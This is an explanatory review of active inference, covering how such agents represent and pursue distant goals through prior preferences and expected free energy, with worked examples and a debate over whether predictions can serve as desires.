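# How predictive-processing agents represent and pursue distant future goals

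## How active inference links prediction, preference and action

Predictive processing is a family of theories in cognitive science which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. Active inference extends these theories from perception to behaviour. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its world that assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent wants, and it acts to make those predictions come true. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed the theory, and researchers have used it to simulate eye movements, reading and navigation. Its account of reflexes is fairly simple, but a goal twenty steps away is harder to account for because the agent must compare possible futures it has not yet observed.

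The idea that perception is unconscious inference goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist. He held that we see whatever objects would have had to be there to produce the impression on our nerves. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) traces the idea from Helmholtz through the engineering of the 1950s, where predictive coding began as a way to compress signals. Neuroscientists applied it to the retina in the 1980s and to the visual cortex in the 1990s. In the mathematician David Mumford's version, a higher cortical area sends down a reconstruction of what the lower area should be receiving, and the lower area sends back the features that the reconstruction missed. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard then separated inference, which estimates the present state of the world, from learning, which adjusts the model linking causes to sensations. Both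 reduce prediction error, but learning does so more slowly.

The more reliable a prediction error is, the more it should change an estimate. A glimpse of the kerb through fog should shift a driver's estimate less than the same glimpse in daylight. The theory expresses reliability as precision, the inverse of variance, and multiplies each prediction error by its precision before using it to update the estimate. The brain must also estimate precision, and Friston and Parr connect this task with attention. On their account, attending to a signal means giving its errors more weight.

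### How a predicted movement becomes a real one

*The Anatomy of Inference* explains that the brain can resolve a mismatch between predicted and actual input from a muscle in two ways. It can revise its prediction, or it can use the error to drive a movement that makes the input match. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) argues that the motor system works in the second way. In this account, the higher levels of the cortex send down predictions of sensory input from the muscles and joints (proprioceptive predictions), and the body moves to fulfil them.

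*Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) describes how a spinal reflex fulfils predictions about the body's posture. Sensory fibres carry the muscle's length, and how fast it is changing, to the spinal cord, while a descending signal carries the predicted values. The cord in effect subtracts one from the other, and the difference drives a motor neuron that contracts the muscle. The contraction brings the sensed length closer to the predicted one until the difference disappears and the net force falls to zero. Precision sets the gain, so a more confident prediction produces a brisker correction. The cortex never has to work out which forces will produce the posture, so the account does not need the separate "inverse model" that optimal control theory uses to turn goals into motor commands. Parr and colleagues compare the process to the Ouija board, where a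 strong expectation that the hand will move can be enough to move it.

The evidence for this account is indirect, and most of it is anatomical and clinical. The primary motor cortex has few cells in the layer that elsewhere receives ascending errors, which fits the idea that the spinal cord resolves most motor errors itself. Damage to the descending tracts, as after a stroke, makes reflexes brisker, and Parr and colleagues infer that the tracts normally keep the gain low. But proponents of a related theory, the Equilibrium Point Hypothesis, explain stiffness after a stroke by a change in the muscle's threshold length, so the clinical evidence fits both accounts.

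In this circuit, "prediction" means the input the model expects now, not a forecast. A reflex closes a gap that already exists between expected and actual input. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) call this behaviour reactive, with the thermostat as their example, and distinguish it from the behaviour of agents whose models include the later consequences of their own actions. Only agents with such models can choose between futures.

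### The parts of the model

Researchers usually model planning with discrete time steps and a finite number of world states, rather than with continuous quantities such as muscle length. Engineers call this kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent observes the state only through its effects. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) is the standard synthesis.

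In an invented example, a bird can visit one of two bushes. The year is either wet or dry, and the bird initially considers them equally likely. The old bush has a 90% chance of bearing berries in either kind of year. The young bush has a 90% chance in a wet year and a 10% chance in a dry year.

| Part of the model | What it is | For the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Latent states | Conditions the agent must infer | The kind of year, and which bush the bird is at |
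| Outcomes | Observations the agent receives | Berries or no berries |
| Likelihood (matrix A) | Probability of each outcome in each state | 0.9 or 0.1, as above |
| Transitions (matrix B, one for each action) | Probability of each next state | Flying changes the bush; the year stays as it is |
| Initial beliefs (vector D) | Starting probabilities of the states | 0.5 wet, 0.5 dry |
| Prior preference | A distribution favouring wanted outcomes | 0.8 berries, 0.2 none |
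| Policy | A sequence of actions | "Old bush" or "young bush" |

The likelihood, the transitions and the initial beliefs make up the core of the generative model. Given a policy, they are enough to produce an imagined history by drawing a first state, generating an outcome from it, moving to the next state, and so on. Precision here is a property of the likelihood. At infinite precision the state fully determines the outcome, and at zero precision, as *Precision and False Perceptual Inference* points out, outcomes are random whatever the state.

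In active inference, "policy" usually means a fixed sequence of actions, whereas in reinforcement learning it means a rule that assigns an action to every state, as Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. The preference of 0.8 for berries is written as a probability, but it represents what the agent wants, not how often bushes bear fruit. Da Costa and colleagues suppose that some of these preferences in animals are innate and cannot be revised, such as the human "expectation" of a body temperature near 37 °C.

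### Variational free energy and the present

Suppose the bird visits the young bush and finds berries. What should it now believe about the year? Bayes' rule answers exactly in so small a world. Wet with berries had a probability of 0.45 and dry with berries 0.05, so berries had a probability of 0.5 altogether and the year is now wet with probability 0.9. In a realistic world the sum over all possible states is far too long to carry out. Active inference therefore borrows a method from statistics: take an approximate belief q(s) about the states, and adjust it until it minimises the variational free energy

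F = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

where E is an average taken under q, and p(o, s) is the probability the generative model gives to the outcome and the state together. Rearranging gives

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s given o)]

The first term is the surprise (or surprisal) of the outcome, which is large when the model gave the outcome a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so F is an upper bound on surprise, and F equals the surprise when the belief is exactly right. If the bird sees the berries but stays at even odds, F is 1.20 (in natural-log units). If it raises its probability of a wet year to 0.9, F falls to 0.69, which is the surprise, −ln 0.5.

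F also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from where it started, and accuracy measures how well the belief explains the observation. For the bird's corrected belief, complexity is 0.37 and accuracy is −0.33, so F is again 0.69 (the rounded figures give 0.70). Minimising F therefore favours a belief that explains the observation well without moving further than necessary from where it started.

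The bird cannot lower F below 0.69 here by changing its beliefs, because the surprise of an outcome that has already happened is fixed. It has to act to get less surprising outcomes.

### Expected free energy and the future

Variational free energy cannot score an action directly because its formula needs an actual outcome, as Parr and Friston (2018) explain in *Generalised free energy and active inference*. Outcomes are available for the past and present but not for the future. Without an outcome, the rest of the formula doesn't account for the fact that observations will arrive.

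They solve this by averaging over the outcomes that a policy is predicted to produce, which gives the expected free energy, G. G has almost the same form as F, but it averages over future outcomes as well as states, and it replaces a neutral forecast of outcomes with the agent's prior preference, written c(o) below. Parr and Friston argue by reductio that an agent should minimise G: if action fulfils prior beliefs and minimises free energy, the only prior belief about action that an agent can consistently hold is that it will choose policies that minimise free energy. This is an argument from consistency more than a derivation, and the origin of G is still disputed. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) does without G.

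Theorists write G in two ways. The first is

G = risk + ambiguity = D[q(o) ‖ c(o)] + E[H(o given s)]

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts under the policy and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty (the entropy, H) about what the agent would observe even if it knew the state. A dark room is highly ambiguous, and switching on the light lowers the ambiguity. The second is

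G = −epistemic value − pragmatic value = −I(s; o) − E[ln c(o)]

Epistemic value is the mutual information between states and outcomes, which is how much the agent expects its beliefs to shift once it sees the outcome. Parr (2020), in *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)*, compares it to the value of an experiment. An experiment has no value if we already know the result or if its readings are all noise. Its value is the total uncertainty about the result minus the part that is noise. Pragmatic value is the average log probability of the predicted outcomes under the agent's preferences, and it plays the role of expected reward in other frameworks.

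*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that the two forms give the same number because risk and ambiguity each contain part of the information term. That term is the mutual information, which equals the entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the ambiguity. Risk includes the entropy with a minus sign, and the other part is the ambiguity term.

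### The two bushes in numbers

Here is every term for the bird before its first visit, when wet and dry are equally likely.

| | Old bush | Young bush |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes (berries, none) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Risk | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037 | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 |
| Ambiguity | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 | 0.325 (the same sum in a wet or a dry year) |
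| **G as risk + ambiguity** | **0.362** | **0.548** |
| Epistemic value | 0.325 − 0.325 = 0 | 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 |
| Pragmatic value | 0.9 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = −0.362 | 0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2 = −0.916 |
| **G as −epistemic − pragmatic** | **0.362** | **0.548** |

The bird chooses the old bush because it has the lower score. Visiting it teaches the bird nothing about the year but provides food. The young bush's score is lowered by 0.368 for what a visit would reveal, but this does not make up for the missed meals. With a milder preference, 0.6 for berries and 0.4 for none, the scores become 0.551 for the old bush and 0.345 for the young one, so the bird explores. In this formula, only the strength of the preference determines how much food the bird will give up for information.

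The two bushes in the table have the same ambiguity even though one is more informative, and the whole difference in information appears in the risk column. Risk also increases when an outcome is more frequent than preferred, because divergence grows with a departure in either direction. The old bush therefore receives a small penalty of 0.037 for producing berries *more* often than the preferred 0.8. A bush that never failed would still do better overall, because its total of 0.223 would be lower than that of either bush in the table.

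### From scores to choices

Active inference treats the policy as one more unknown to infer, rather than simply picking the one with the lowest score. This approach is called planning as inference. *Forward and Backward Inference in Spatial Cognition* credits Hagai Attias, Marc Toussaint and others with the idea of taking the starting state and the desired goal state as given and inferring the controls that connect them. In a reward-based version described in *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons*, the agent assumes that it will do well and infers which policy makes that assumption most plausible.

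A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of −G for each policy and dividing each result by their total. For the bird, e to the −0.362 is 0.696 for the old bush, and e to the −0.548 is 0.578 for the young bush, so their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45.

The bird chooses hesitantly under this rule, but Da Costa and colleagues describe an extension that multiplies G by a further number before taking the softmax. This number is another precision, representing confidence in the choice of policy, and several studies associate it with the firing of dopamine neurons. At a precision of 4 the bird chooses the old bush with probability 0.68, and at 16 with probability 0.95. As precision rises further, the bird comes closer to always choosing the best policy. Evidence that arrives while a policy is under way also affects that policy's probability. *Unveiling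 the Aha! moment* gives the probabilities as a softmax of −G before the evidence arrives and of −G − F afterwards, so a policy becomes less probable if it explains the latest observations badly.

The scores change with the bird's beliefs, even when nothing about the bushes has changed. Suppose the bird visits the young bush, finds berries, and concludes that the year is wet with probability 0.9. The epistemic value of a second visit drops from 0.368 to 0.146, since there is less left to learn. But the chance of berries there has risen to 0.82, so G for the young bush is now 0.326, slightly better than the old bush's 0.362. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) draws the strong conclusion from this dependence that an agent can learn a fixed mapping from observations to beliefs but cannot learn curiosity as a fixed mapping, because what is worth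 finding out depends on what the agent already believes.

### Why distance in time is a difficulty

The bird looked only one step ahead. For a longer policy, the agent usually calculates G for each future step up to the planning horizon and adds the results. Parr and Friston use a small maze to show why the extra steps matter. A simulated animal starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze. One arm delivers the reward with a 90% chance, but which arm it is varies from trial to trial, and an animal that enters either arm cannot leave it. A cue at another location shows which arm is more likely to hold the reward. Visiting the cue brings no reward at that step but helps the animal choose between the arms afterwards, so an agent has to look beyond the next outcome to take that benefit into account. One-step epistemic value can partly substitute for looking further ahead because it favours visiting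 the cue for its information, whether or not the agent will have any later use for it.

Adding up scores over future steps is hard to do well because every outcome in the sum is imagined. The score of a distant step is only as accurate as the predicted transitions that lead to it, and the agent can't use observations to correct those predictions until it gets there. Parr and Friston explore an alternative that treats future outcomes as latent states. The policy probabilities keep the same form, but preferences now enter the model directly. The agent's beliefs about intervening states therefore shift towards those that lead to preferred outcomes, which Parr and Friston call an optimistic distortion.

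The other problem is the number of possible futures. Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, note that this number grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so agents often evaluate a shorter period, take one action and then plan again. If the bird chooses between two bushes on each of twenty visits, it has 1,048,576 possible policies.

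## How a distant goal is written into the agent's model

How far ahead an agent has to search depends partly on how its designer writes the goal. The goal takes the form of a prior preference, like the bird's preference for berries. The designer chooses whether the preference favours one state or several, whether it stays the same or changes from step to step, and whether it covers the agent's observations or the hidden states behind them. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) that researchers have paid hardly any attention to these choices, although the choices affect what the agent does and learns.

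### A corridor of ten cells

A hypothetical agent starts in cell 1 of a straight corridor, and its goal is cell 10, nine steps to the right. At each step it moves left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It always sees which cell it is in and its moves never fail, so ambiguity is zero and G for a step is −ln of the preference for the cell where the agent lands. The table shows how the agent's first move scores under three forms of the goal.

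| Form of the goal | Move right, to cell 2 | Move left, into the wall | Steps the agent must look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-cell preference: 0.91 for cell 10, 0.01 for every other cell | 4.61 | 4.61 | 9 |
| Graded preference: each cell twice as preferred as the one before | 6.24 | 6.93 | 1 |
| Intended state: cell 10 | No penalty | Penalty | 1, after working backward from cell 10 |

The last-cell preference gives the agent no direction at the start, because every cell within eight steps is equally unwanted. If the agent plans nine steps ahead, it has 512 possible policies. The best one, nine moves to the right, scores 36.9, and the other 511 each score 41.4. The best policy is 91 times as probable as any other single policy, but there are so many others that its probability is only 0.15. Raising the precision to 4 makes the agent almost certain to choose it.

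With the graded preference, the agent can head the right way by planning a single step. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, make the same comparison in a grid where the goal is eight steps away. An agent with a graded preference can reach the goal by planning about four steps ahead. They call an agent that prefers only the goal cell "blind" because it has to plan all eight steps to find its best first move.

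A graded preference works only if the designer already knows roughly which way the agent should go. Suppose we fold the corridor into a hairpin, so that cell 1 lies beside cell 10 with a wall between them. If the designer grades the cells by straight-line distance from the goal in cell 10, cell 1 scores better than cell 2 and the agent never leaves cell 1.

The agent can also work out its first step from the intended state, but only because it knows the corridor's layout. Cell 9 leads to cell 10, cell 8 leads to cell 9, and so on back to the start, so to arrive in nine steps the agent must be in cell 2 after the first. Friston and colleagues penalize policies that would take the agent off such a path.

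### Goals that change from step to step

If the last-cell preference applies at every step, the agent does better the sooner it arrives, because each step spent in cell 10 carries a penalty of 0.09 instead of 4.61. If the preference applies only to the final step, the agent has no reason to arrive early. Given twelve steps, it is indifferent between walking straight to cell 10 and wandering first, as long as it is there at step 12. But if it plans fewer than twelve steps ahead, all its plans score the same, since no earlier step affects the score.

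A designer can also set a goal for each step, with cell 2 as the goal for step 1, cell 3 for step 2 and so on. Torresan and colleagues call this goal shaping. They tested it with hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one state, and soft goals, which spread it out. Their simulated agents started in one corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the opposite corner in four moves. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what their actions did. Of the 256 possible policies, six reached the goal. Ten agents of each kind made 200 attempts.

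All the agents with a hard timetable succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards. Those with a soft timetable took longer to learn the task and still failed occasionally afterwards. Agents with one unchanging goal learned more slowly, and their success rate fell sharply around the fiftieth attempt before recovering to at least 60% in most attempts. Among these agents, soft goals worked slightly better than hard ones. However, the grid had no obstacles and the soft goals depended on distance, so cells closer to the goal were better positions.

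Agents that followed the timetable settled on a single route, while the others eventually found all six and learned more about the effects of their actions. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this knowledge might help if something blocked a route, though they did not test this. A hard timetable can fail after a single slip. If the corridor agent is still in cell 1 after the first step, its next target is cell 3, which is now two steps away. Cells 1 and 2 score equally badly, so an agent planning one step ahead has no reason to move towards the target. A soft timetable that gave some credit for being near the target would still favour cell 2.

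Torresan and colleagues attribute the steep fall in success to the fact that, under a sharp preference, a vague prediction has a lower risk than a confident prediction of the wrong place. In the corridor, with the last-cell preference, a policy certain to leave the agent in cell 1 has a risk of 4.61. If the agent doesn't know where a policy leads, and so gives all ten cells equal probability, the risk is only 1.85. Of the difference, 0.45 comes from the one-in-ten chance of landing on the goal, and the other 2.30 comes from the uncertainty of the prediction itself.

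This bonus encourages agents to try unfamiliar policies and find out where they lead, but it can also make failing policies more probable than successful ones. The agents in the experiment usually reached the goal anyway because they chose actions by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommended each one, instead of following the single most probable policy.

### Outcomes and latent states

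If the agent can see which cell it is in, it makes no difference whether the goal concerns outcomes or latent states. If it can see only whether there is an end wall beside it, cells 1 and 10 look the same. If the designer then writes the goal as an outcome, "see a wall", an agent in cell 1 has already achieved it and has no reason to leave.

A goal of being in cell 10 avoids this mistake, but the agent's model must then include ten separate cells, and the agent must have a good idea of which one it is in. If it starts beside a wall without knowing which end it is at, it has to find out, for example by trying to move right. If it still sees a wall, it is in cell 10.

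*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent designed for worlds where different states look alike. Its model contains several latent states, or "clones", for each observation, which the agent tells apart by context, such as its previous location and actions. The paper sets the agent's target using observations, which both the agent and someone outside it can refer to, because the latent states are private to the agent. The agent then uses its model to raise its preference for the states that lead to the target. For example, an animal that prefers to see food would come to prefer the places in a maze that lead to it.

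Friston and colleagues distinguish preferences over outcomes, which apply all along a path, from an intended state, which fixes only where the path ends. An agent can have both kinds of goal at once. In one of their simulations, an agent intended to reach a particular place in a maze and also preferred white squares to black ones. It took a short cut across a black square when the preference for white was mild, but followed a route of about twenty steps that stayed on white when the preference was strong.

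They also compared the two kinds of goal on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the agent rearranges four coloured balls on three towers to match a target. Both agents looked only one move ahead. The agent that preferred the target's appearance failed on problems that needed five or more moves, while the agent with the target arrangement as its intended state solved all 100 problems. Some arrangements look like the target but are many moves away from it, just as cell 1 of the hairpin is close to cell 10 but nine steps away. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the goal, because only the successful agent worked backward from its goal.

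Friston and colleagues call behaviour "intentional" only when it is directed at an intended state, which requires precise beliefs about latent states. They conclude that a baby could not act intentionally because its model is not precise enough. This conclusion follows from their definition and is not an empirical finding about babies.

### Preferences over whole trajectories

Some goals depend on what has already happened. Suppose the corridor agent has to go to cell 10 and come back. In cell 5 it should go right if it has not yet been to cell 10, and left if it has. A fixed preference over cells cannot express this, and a timetable of preferred cells can do so only while the agent keeps to schedule.

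In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) allow for such goals by defining preferences over whole trajectories of states and observations. Their agent has a prediction model, which describes what its actions will lead to, and a preference model, which describes how it would like events to unfold. At each step it updates both models on its history. It then scores each sequence of actions by risk plus ambiguity as usual, except that risk now compares whole predicted trajectories with preferred ones. Once the corridor agent has been to cell 10, the remaining preferred trajectories are those that lead back to cell 1.

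The two models have to agree wherever they overlap. For example, if both specify how likely each state is to produce each observation, those probabilities must match. Otherwise the agent could prefer one state while also preferring observations that this state never produces.

Ten cells and nine steps allow a billion trajectories, most of them impossible to walk. That is too many to list, so the designer needs a compact way to describe the preferred ones. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of a hidden Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present one, so for the return trip the designer would have to include "has been to cell 10" as part of the state. In a special case, the agent has the same preference at every step, whatever its history. Their simulation, a two-step maze, uses this special case, so it does not test preferences that depend on history.

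### Learning what to prefer

An agent can learn some or all of its preferences from experience. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and Friston (2019) let agents begin with no preference between outcomes and learn one by counting the outcomes they experience. The distribution over preferred outcomes starts flat and sharpens as the counts grow. They consider an agent successful if it learns a consistent way of behaving and maintains it. By this standard, a corridor agent that came to prefer cell 3 because it happened to start out there would be successful, even if the only food was in cell 10.

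Paul and colleagues use rewards to teach the agent a graded preference. Their rule, adapted from a method in control theory called Z-learning, updates the desirability c of an observation o after the agent receives a reward r and sees the next observation o′:

c(o) ← (1 − η) c(o) + η eʳ c(o′)

The learning rate η determines how much weight the new information gets. Suppose that in the corridor the desirability of cell 10 stays at 1 and each step has a reward of −0.69. After many walks to the right, the desirability of each cell settles at half that of the next: 0.5 for cell 9, 0.25 for cell 8, and 0.002 for cell 1. A softmax turns these numbers into the preference distribution. The agent now prefers to move right from every cell, but this preference is weakest farthest from the goal, because the difference in G between adjacent cells falls from 0.5 at the goal end to 0.002 at the start.

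In the grid simulations, agents that learned preferences in this way improved with practice while planning only one step ahead, but they did worse than an agent that preferred only the goal cell and planned 80 steps ahead. The deep planner also had an advantage when the goal moved every ten attempts, because it could replace its old goal, while an agent with learned preferences had to build up a new slope of preferences toward the new goal.

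This rule also relies on external rewards, which active inference tries to avoid. Torresan and colleagues argue that the two approaches have more in common than their proponents often claim, since specifying a preference is effectively the same as designing a reward function. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, propose learning preferences from the behaviour of experts instead. An agent could learn what to prefer by watching others walk the length of the corridor.

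### Buying food when not hungry

In living things, the most basic preferences concern the body. *Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2023) compares the preference for a normal body temperature to a set point in a control system. A departure from it prompts a correction, such as widening the blood vessels or looking for shade. But people also buy food when they are not hungry, so some goals must be able to guide behaviour without a bodily error to trigger them.

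Pezzulo (2017), in *Tracing the Roots of Cognition in Predictive Processing*, explains distant goals as goals that have gradually become detached from needs. In the simplest case, low glucose produces a prediction error, the animal finds and eats an apple, and the error disappears. The body already anticipates parts of this cycle. An animal salivates before it eats, and can stop eating before its glucose has recovered because its model predicts it has had enough.

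As the model learns regularities over longer periods, it can represent the connection between buying food now and being well fed later. The goal of buying food then produces an error signal of its own, before glucose falls. Pezzulo points out that waiting for the bodily signal would be more dangerous. If the only food is in cell 10 of the corridor, an agent that waits until it is hungry has to walk nine steps before it can eat.

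It is unclear how far goals can depart from bodily needs. Pezzulo's account suggests some limit, because the agent has to reduce prediction errors at every level of its model. Someone who achieves the goal of eating at a good restaurant but leaves hungry may go elsewhere next time. Yet people also pursue ascetic ideals, which can work against the body's needs, and Pezzulo acknowledges that such goals are hard to trace back to survival and reproduction. Culture also shapes more ordinary goals, such as which restaurant to eat at.

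### Ngo's goal-models

Richard Ngo (2026), an AI safety researcher, proposes in *On Goal-Models* thinking of an agent's goals as models of how it wants the world to be, instead of as utility functions. A utility function scores every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features, which Ngo calls "global but shallow". A goal-model is "local but deep" because it describes one wanted state in detail and may not include a way to score the alternatives.

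Ngo's example is someone who wants to build a great cathedral. The builder has an ideal in mind, including how the parts fit together, and keeps moving towards it. But they may be unable to say how far a given cathedral falls short of that ideal, or whether they would prefer some chance of building one cathedral to a different chance of building another. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions, because great architects are often unwilling to compromise on their vision.

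The idea of a goal-model draws on predictive processing, where beliefs and goals are both generative models, so we can speak of the distance between them. But the standard prior preference resembles a utility function, because it gives every outcome a probability whose logarithm serves as a score. An intended state is more like a goal-model because it picks out one state without ranking the others, though any detail about that state has to come from the agent's model of it.

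Ngo describes the proposal as "inchoate" and admits not knowing what a world-model is. Defining one as a generative model of observations seems to Ngo to miss the interesting part, which is how a single prediction comes from many smaller models that are partly inconsistent with each other. The proposal does not yet have an algorithm that could be tested in a corridor or a maze.

Ngo also expects this kind of goal to work best when it is close to being achieved. A rocket fixed on a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. A high school student who wants to run a major company is too far from the goal to steer towards it this way, and first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed.

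## Whether predicting a future can amount to wanting it

Active inference expresses goals as probabilities, which are also the usual way to express beliefs. This causes trouble with distant goals in particular. Suppose a student wants to finish a degree in four years' time but gives herself only a 30% chance, even if she keeps studying. She seems to have two attitudes to the same future, an estimate and a wish. Her estimate should change with each set of exam results, and she can use it to decide whether to keep a second career open. Her wish motivates her to study, and a bad mark need not weaken it. If her mind contained only predictions, a single probability would have to serve as both estimate and motive. A prediction of 0.3 would be accurate but would not explain her effort, while a prediction of 0.9 might explain her effort but would leave her little reason to keep the second career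 open.

Most philosophical theories of action treat predicting a future and wanting it as different in kind. On the Humean theory, named after David Hume, a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Philosophers often describe the difference as one of "direction of fit": a person should revise a belief that doesn't match the world, but an unsatisfied desire gives them a reason to change the world.

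### Desires as predictions

In *Beyond desire?* (2019), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which can cause actions, rather than a separate kind of state. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quote his example of a glass of water, in which wanting to drink it now is predicting that one is drinking it now. The prediction is false at first, so it produces errors, which drinking removes.

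The errors would also disappear if the person stopped expecting a drink, which is often easier than finding one. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that precision largely determines whether an agent acts to fulfil a prediction or revises it, with higher precision favouring action. Some predictions about the body are precise from birth, habits become precise through repetition, and people pick up other expectations from parents and peers. A hunger striker's ideological expectation is temporarily more precise than the signals from the stomach. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz but finds she isn't very good at maths lowers her expectation, so that something like a goal turns into something like a belief.

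This fairly describes a student who gives up, but the student in the example has already lowered her estimate and still wants the degree. Van de Cruys and colleagues would expect her to be more confident than her evidence warrants, because an agent may have to act on a hopeful belief before it can find out whether the belief is true. They add that clinical depression seems to go with both greater realism and less motivation. Optimism may well help people persist, but people also work for outcomes they think are unlikely.

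*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes a further objection from the philosopher Colin Klein. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can drive action only if it resists evidence. Yet an agent that learns the water is contaminated should stop acting on the prediction at once. The agent could have a list of exceptions, but the list would have to cover fasts, hunger strikes and nearly every other situation the agent might meet. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein concludes that the proposed solutions are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable.

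Pessimistic predictions are the hardest case for the view that predicting a distant future can amount to wanting it. *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) describes someone who expects to drink too much on a night out and therefore takes less cash and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make the person drink more. A defender could reply that people do not know their own real predictions, or that the real prediction is "I'll overdrink, or I'll prevent it". Sun and Firestone find the first reply implausible and see no principled way to choose what goes into an either-or prediction. Much long-term planning aims to prevent futures we expect, as when a student who predicts that she will fail statistics hires a tutor.

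### Why one state may not be enough

Yon, Heyes and Press argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) that a prediction cannot work both as a desire and as a belief that responds to evidence, because precision is zero-sum. When the brain gives more weight to a prediction, it gives less to the evidence that could correct it. To reach for a mug, the brain has to predict that the hand is already there and discount the signals that show it isn't. But people can watch their hands as they reach, and they correct the movement if something disturbs it.

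Reaching for a mug takes only a moment, so the brain might be able to discount contrary evidence for that long. The student cannot ignore her marks for four years, so the objection is stronger when the goal is a degree.

Yon and colleagues also cite clinical evidence. People with drug addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions they believe will have no effect. These cases show that more than one state is involved, but a defender of the prediction view could say that both states are predictions, one about how the drug will feel and the other about what the person will do.

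Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish belief from desire, as long as others do. They suggest that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions could restore the distinction, though this would somewhat weaken the hope of explaining everything by error reduction.

### Preferences in models that plan

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) argue that planning models already contain desires under another name. According to Junker and colleagues, Smith et al. identify terms in expected free energy that play the role desires have in folk psychology. Smith et al. do not make the same claim for models of motor control, where the reflex circuit, for example, has no separate term for what the agent wants.

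Putting the student's case into the formula for G shows the difference. Suppose she has a prior preference of 0.9 for having the degree in four years and 0.1 for not having it. Ambiguity is zero, because she will know whether she has the degree.

| | Keep studying | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a degree | 0.3 | 0 |
| Preference for a degree | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| G (all of it risk) | 1.03 | 2.30 |
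| Probability of choosing this policy | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Her two attitudes now have separate numbers. Bad marks would lower the 0.3 but not the 0.9. She will probably keep studying even though she expects to fail, and her accurate forecast lets her keep a second career open. Her overall probability of graduating is 0.23, which includes the chance that she leaves.

Some proponents still describe preferences as beliefs. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook in which Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that a preference for a course of action becomes a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter. Yet the student never predicts a 0.9 probability of earning a degree. Part of the disagreement is over words, since researchers in this field call any probability distribution a belief. Friston and colleagues say they use the term in this narrow mathematical sense, and they leave open whether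 the same treatment could cover beliefs as people experience them.

Junker and colleagues separate two theories that often go by the same name. In "optimistic" predictive processing, agents act because they stubbornly predict good outcomes. In "preference" predictive processing, agents compare the predicted results of each policy with the outcomes they prefer. Junker and colleagues illustrate the second theory with an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue world. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red, so its beliefs and preferences change independently, as a Humean would expect of beliefs and desires.

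This independence disappears if the agent learns its preferences by counting outcomes, as the corridor agent did when it came to prefer cell 3, because the same observations then shape both its beliefs and its preferences. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random at first, happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and therefore eats spaghetti for the rest of its life. People, by contrast, can tell after one bite whether they like a dish. In simulations by Sajid and colleagues (2021), agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

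Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory faces a dilemma. If it includes only one kind of state and one learning rule, it leaves much of human motivation unexplained. If agents can learn values in some other way, it explains more but looks much like reinforcement learning and decision theory, which have always kept value and probability apart. Their case is convincing for the planning models, because anyone can check which numbers a model contains and what changes them. It does not show that brains store preferences separately, which would have to be tested by experiment.

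### Desire as a way of making sense of a situation

A preference of 0.9 measures how strongly the student wants the degree, but not how wanting it affects her on a particular evening. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) approach desire from the enactive tradition, which studies the mind through an organism's interactions with its surroundings. They start from "first priors", predictions that have priority over others in the hierarchy. An agent uses these to make sense of its situation through feeling, and the feeling helps set how much precision it gives to the expected results of its actions. As a result, people tend to experience their surroundings as inviting possibilities for action. To the student, an empty seat in the library might look like a place to work.

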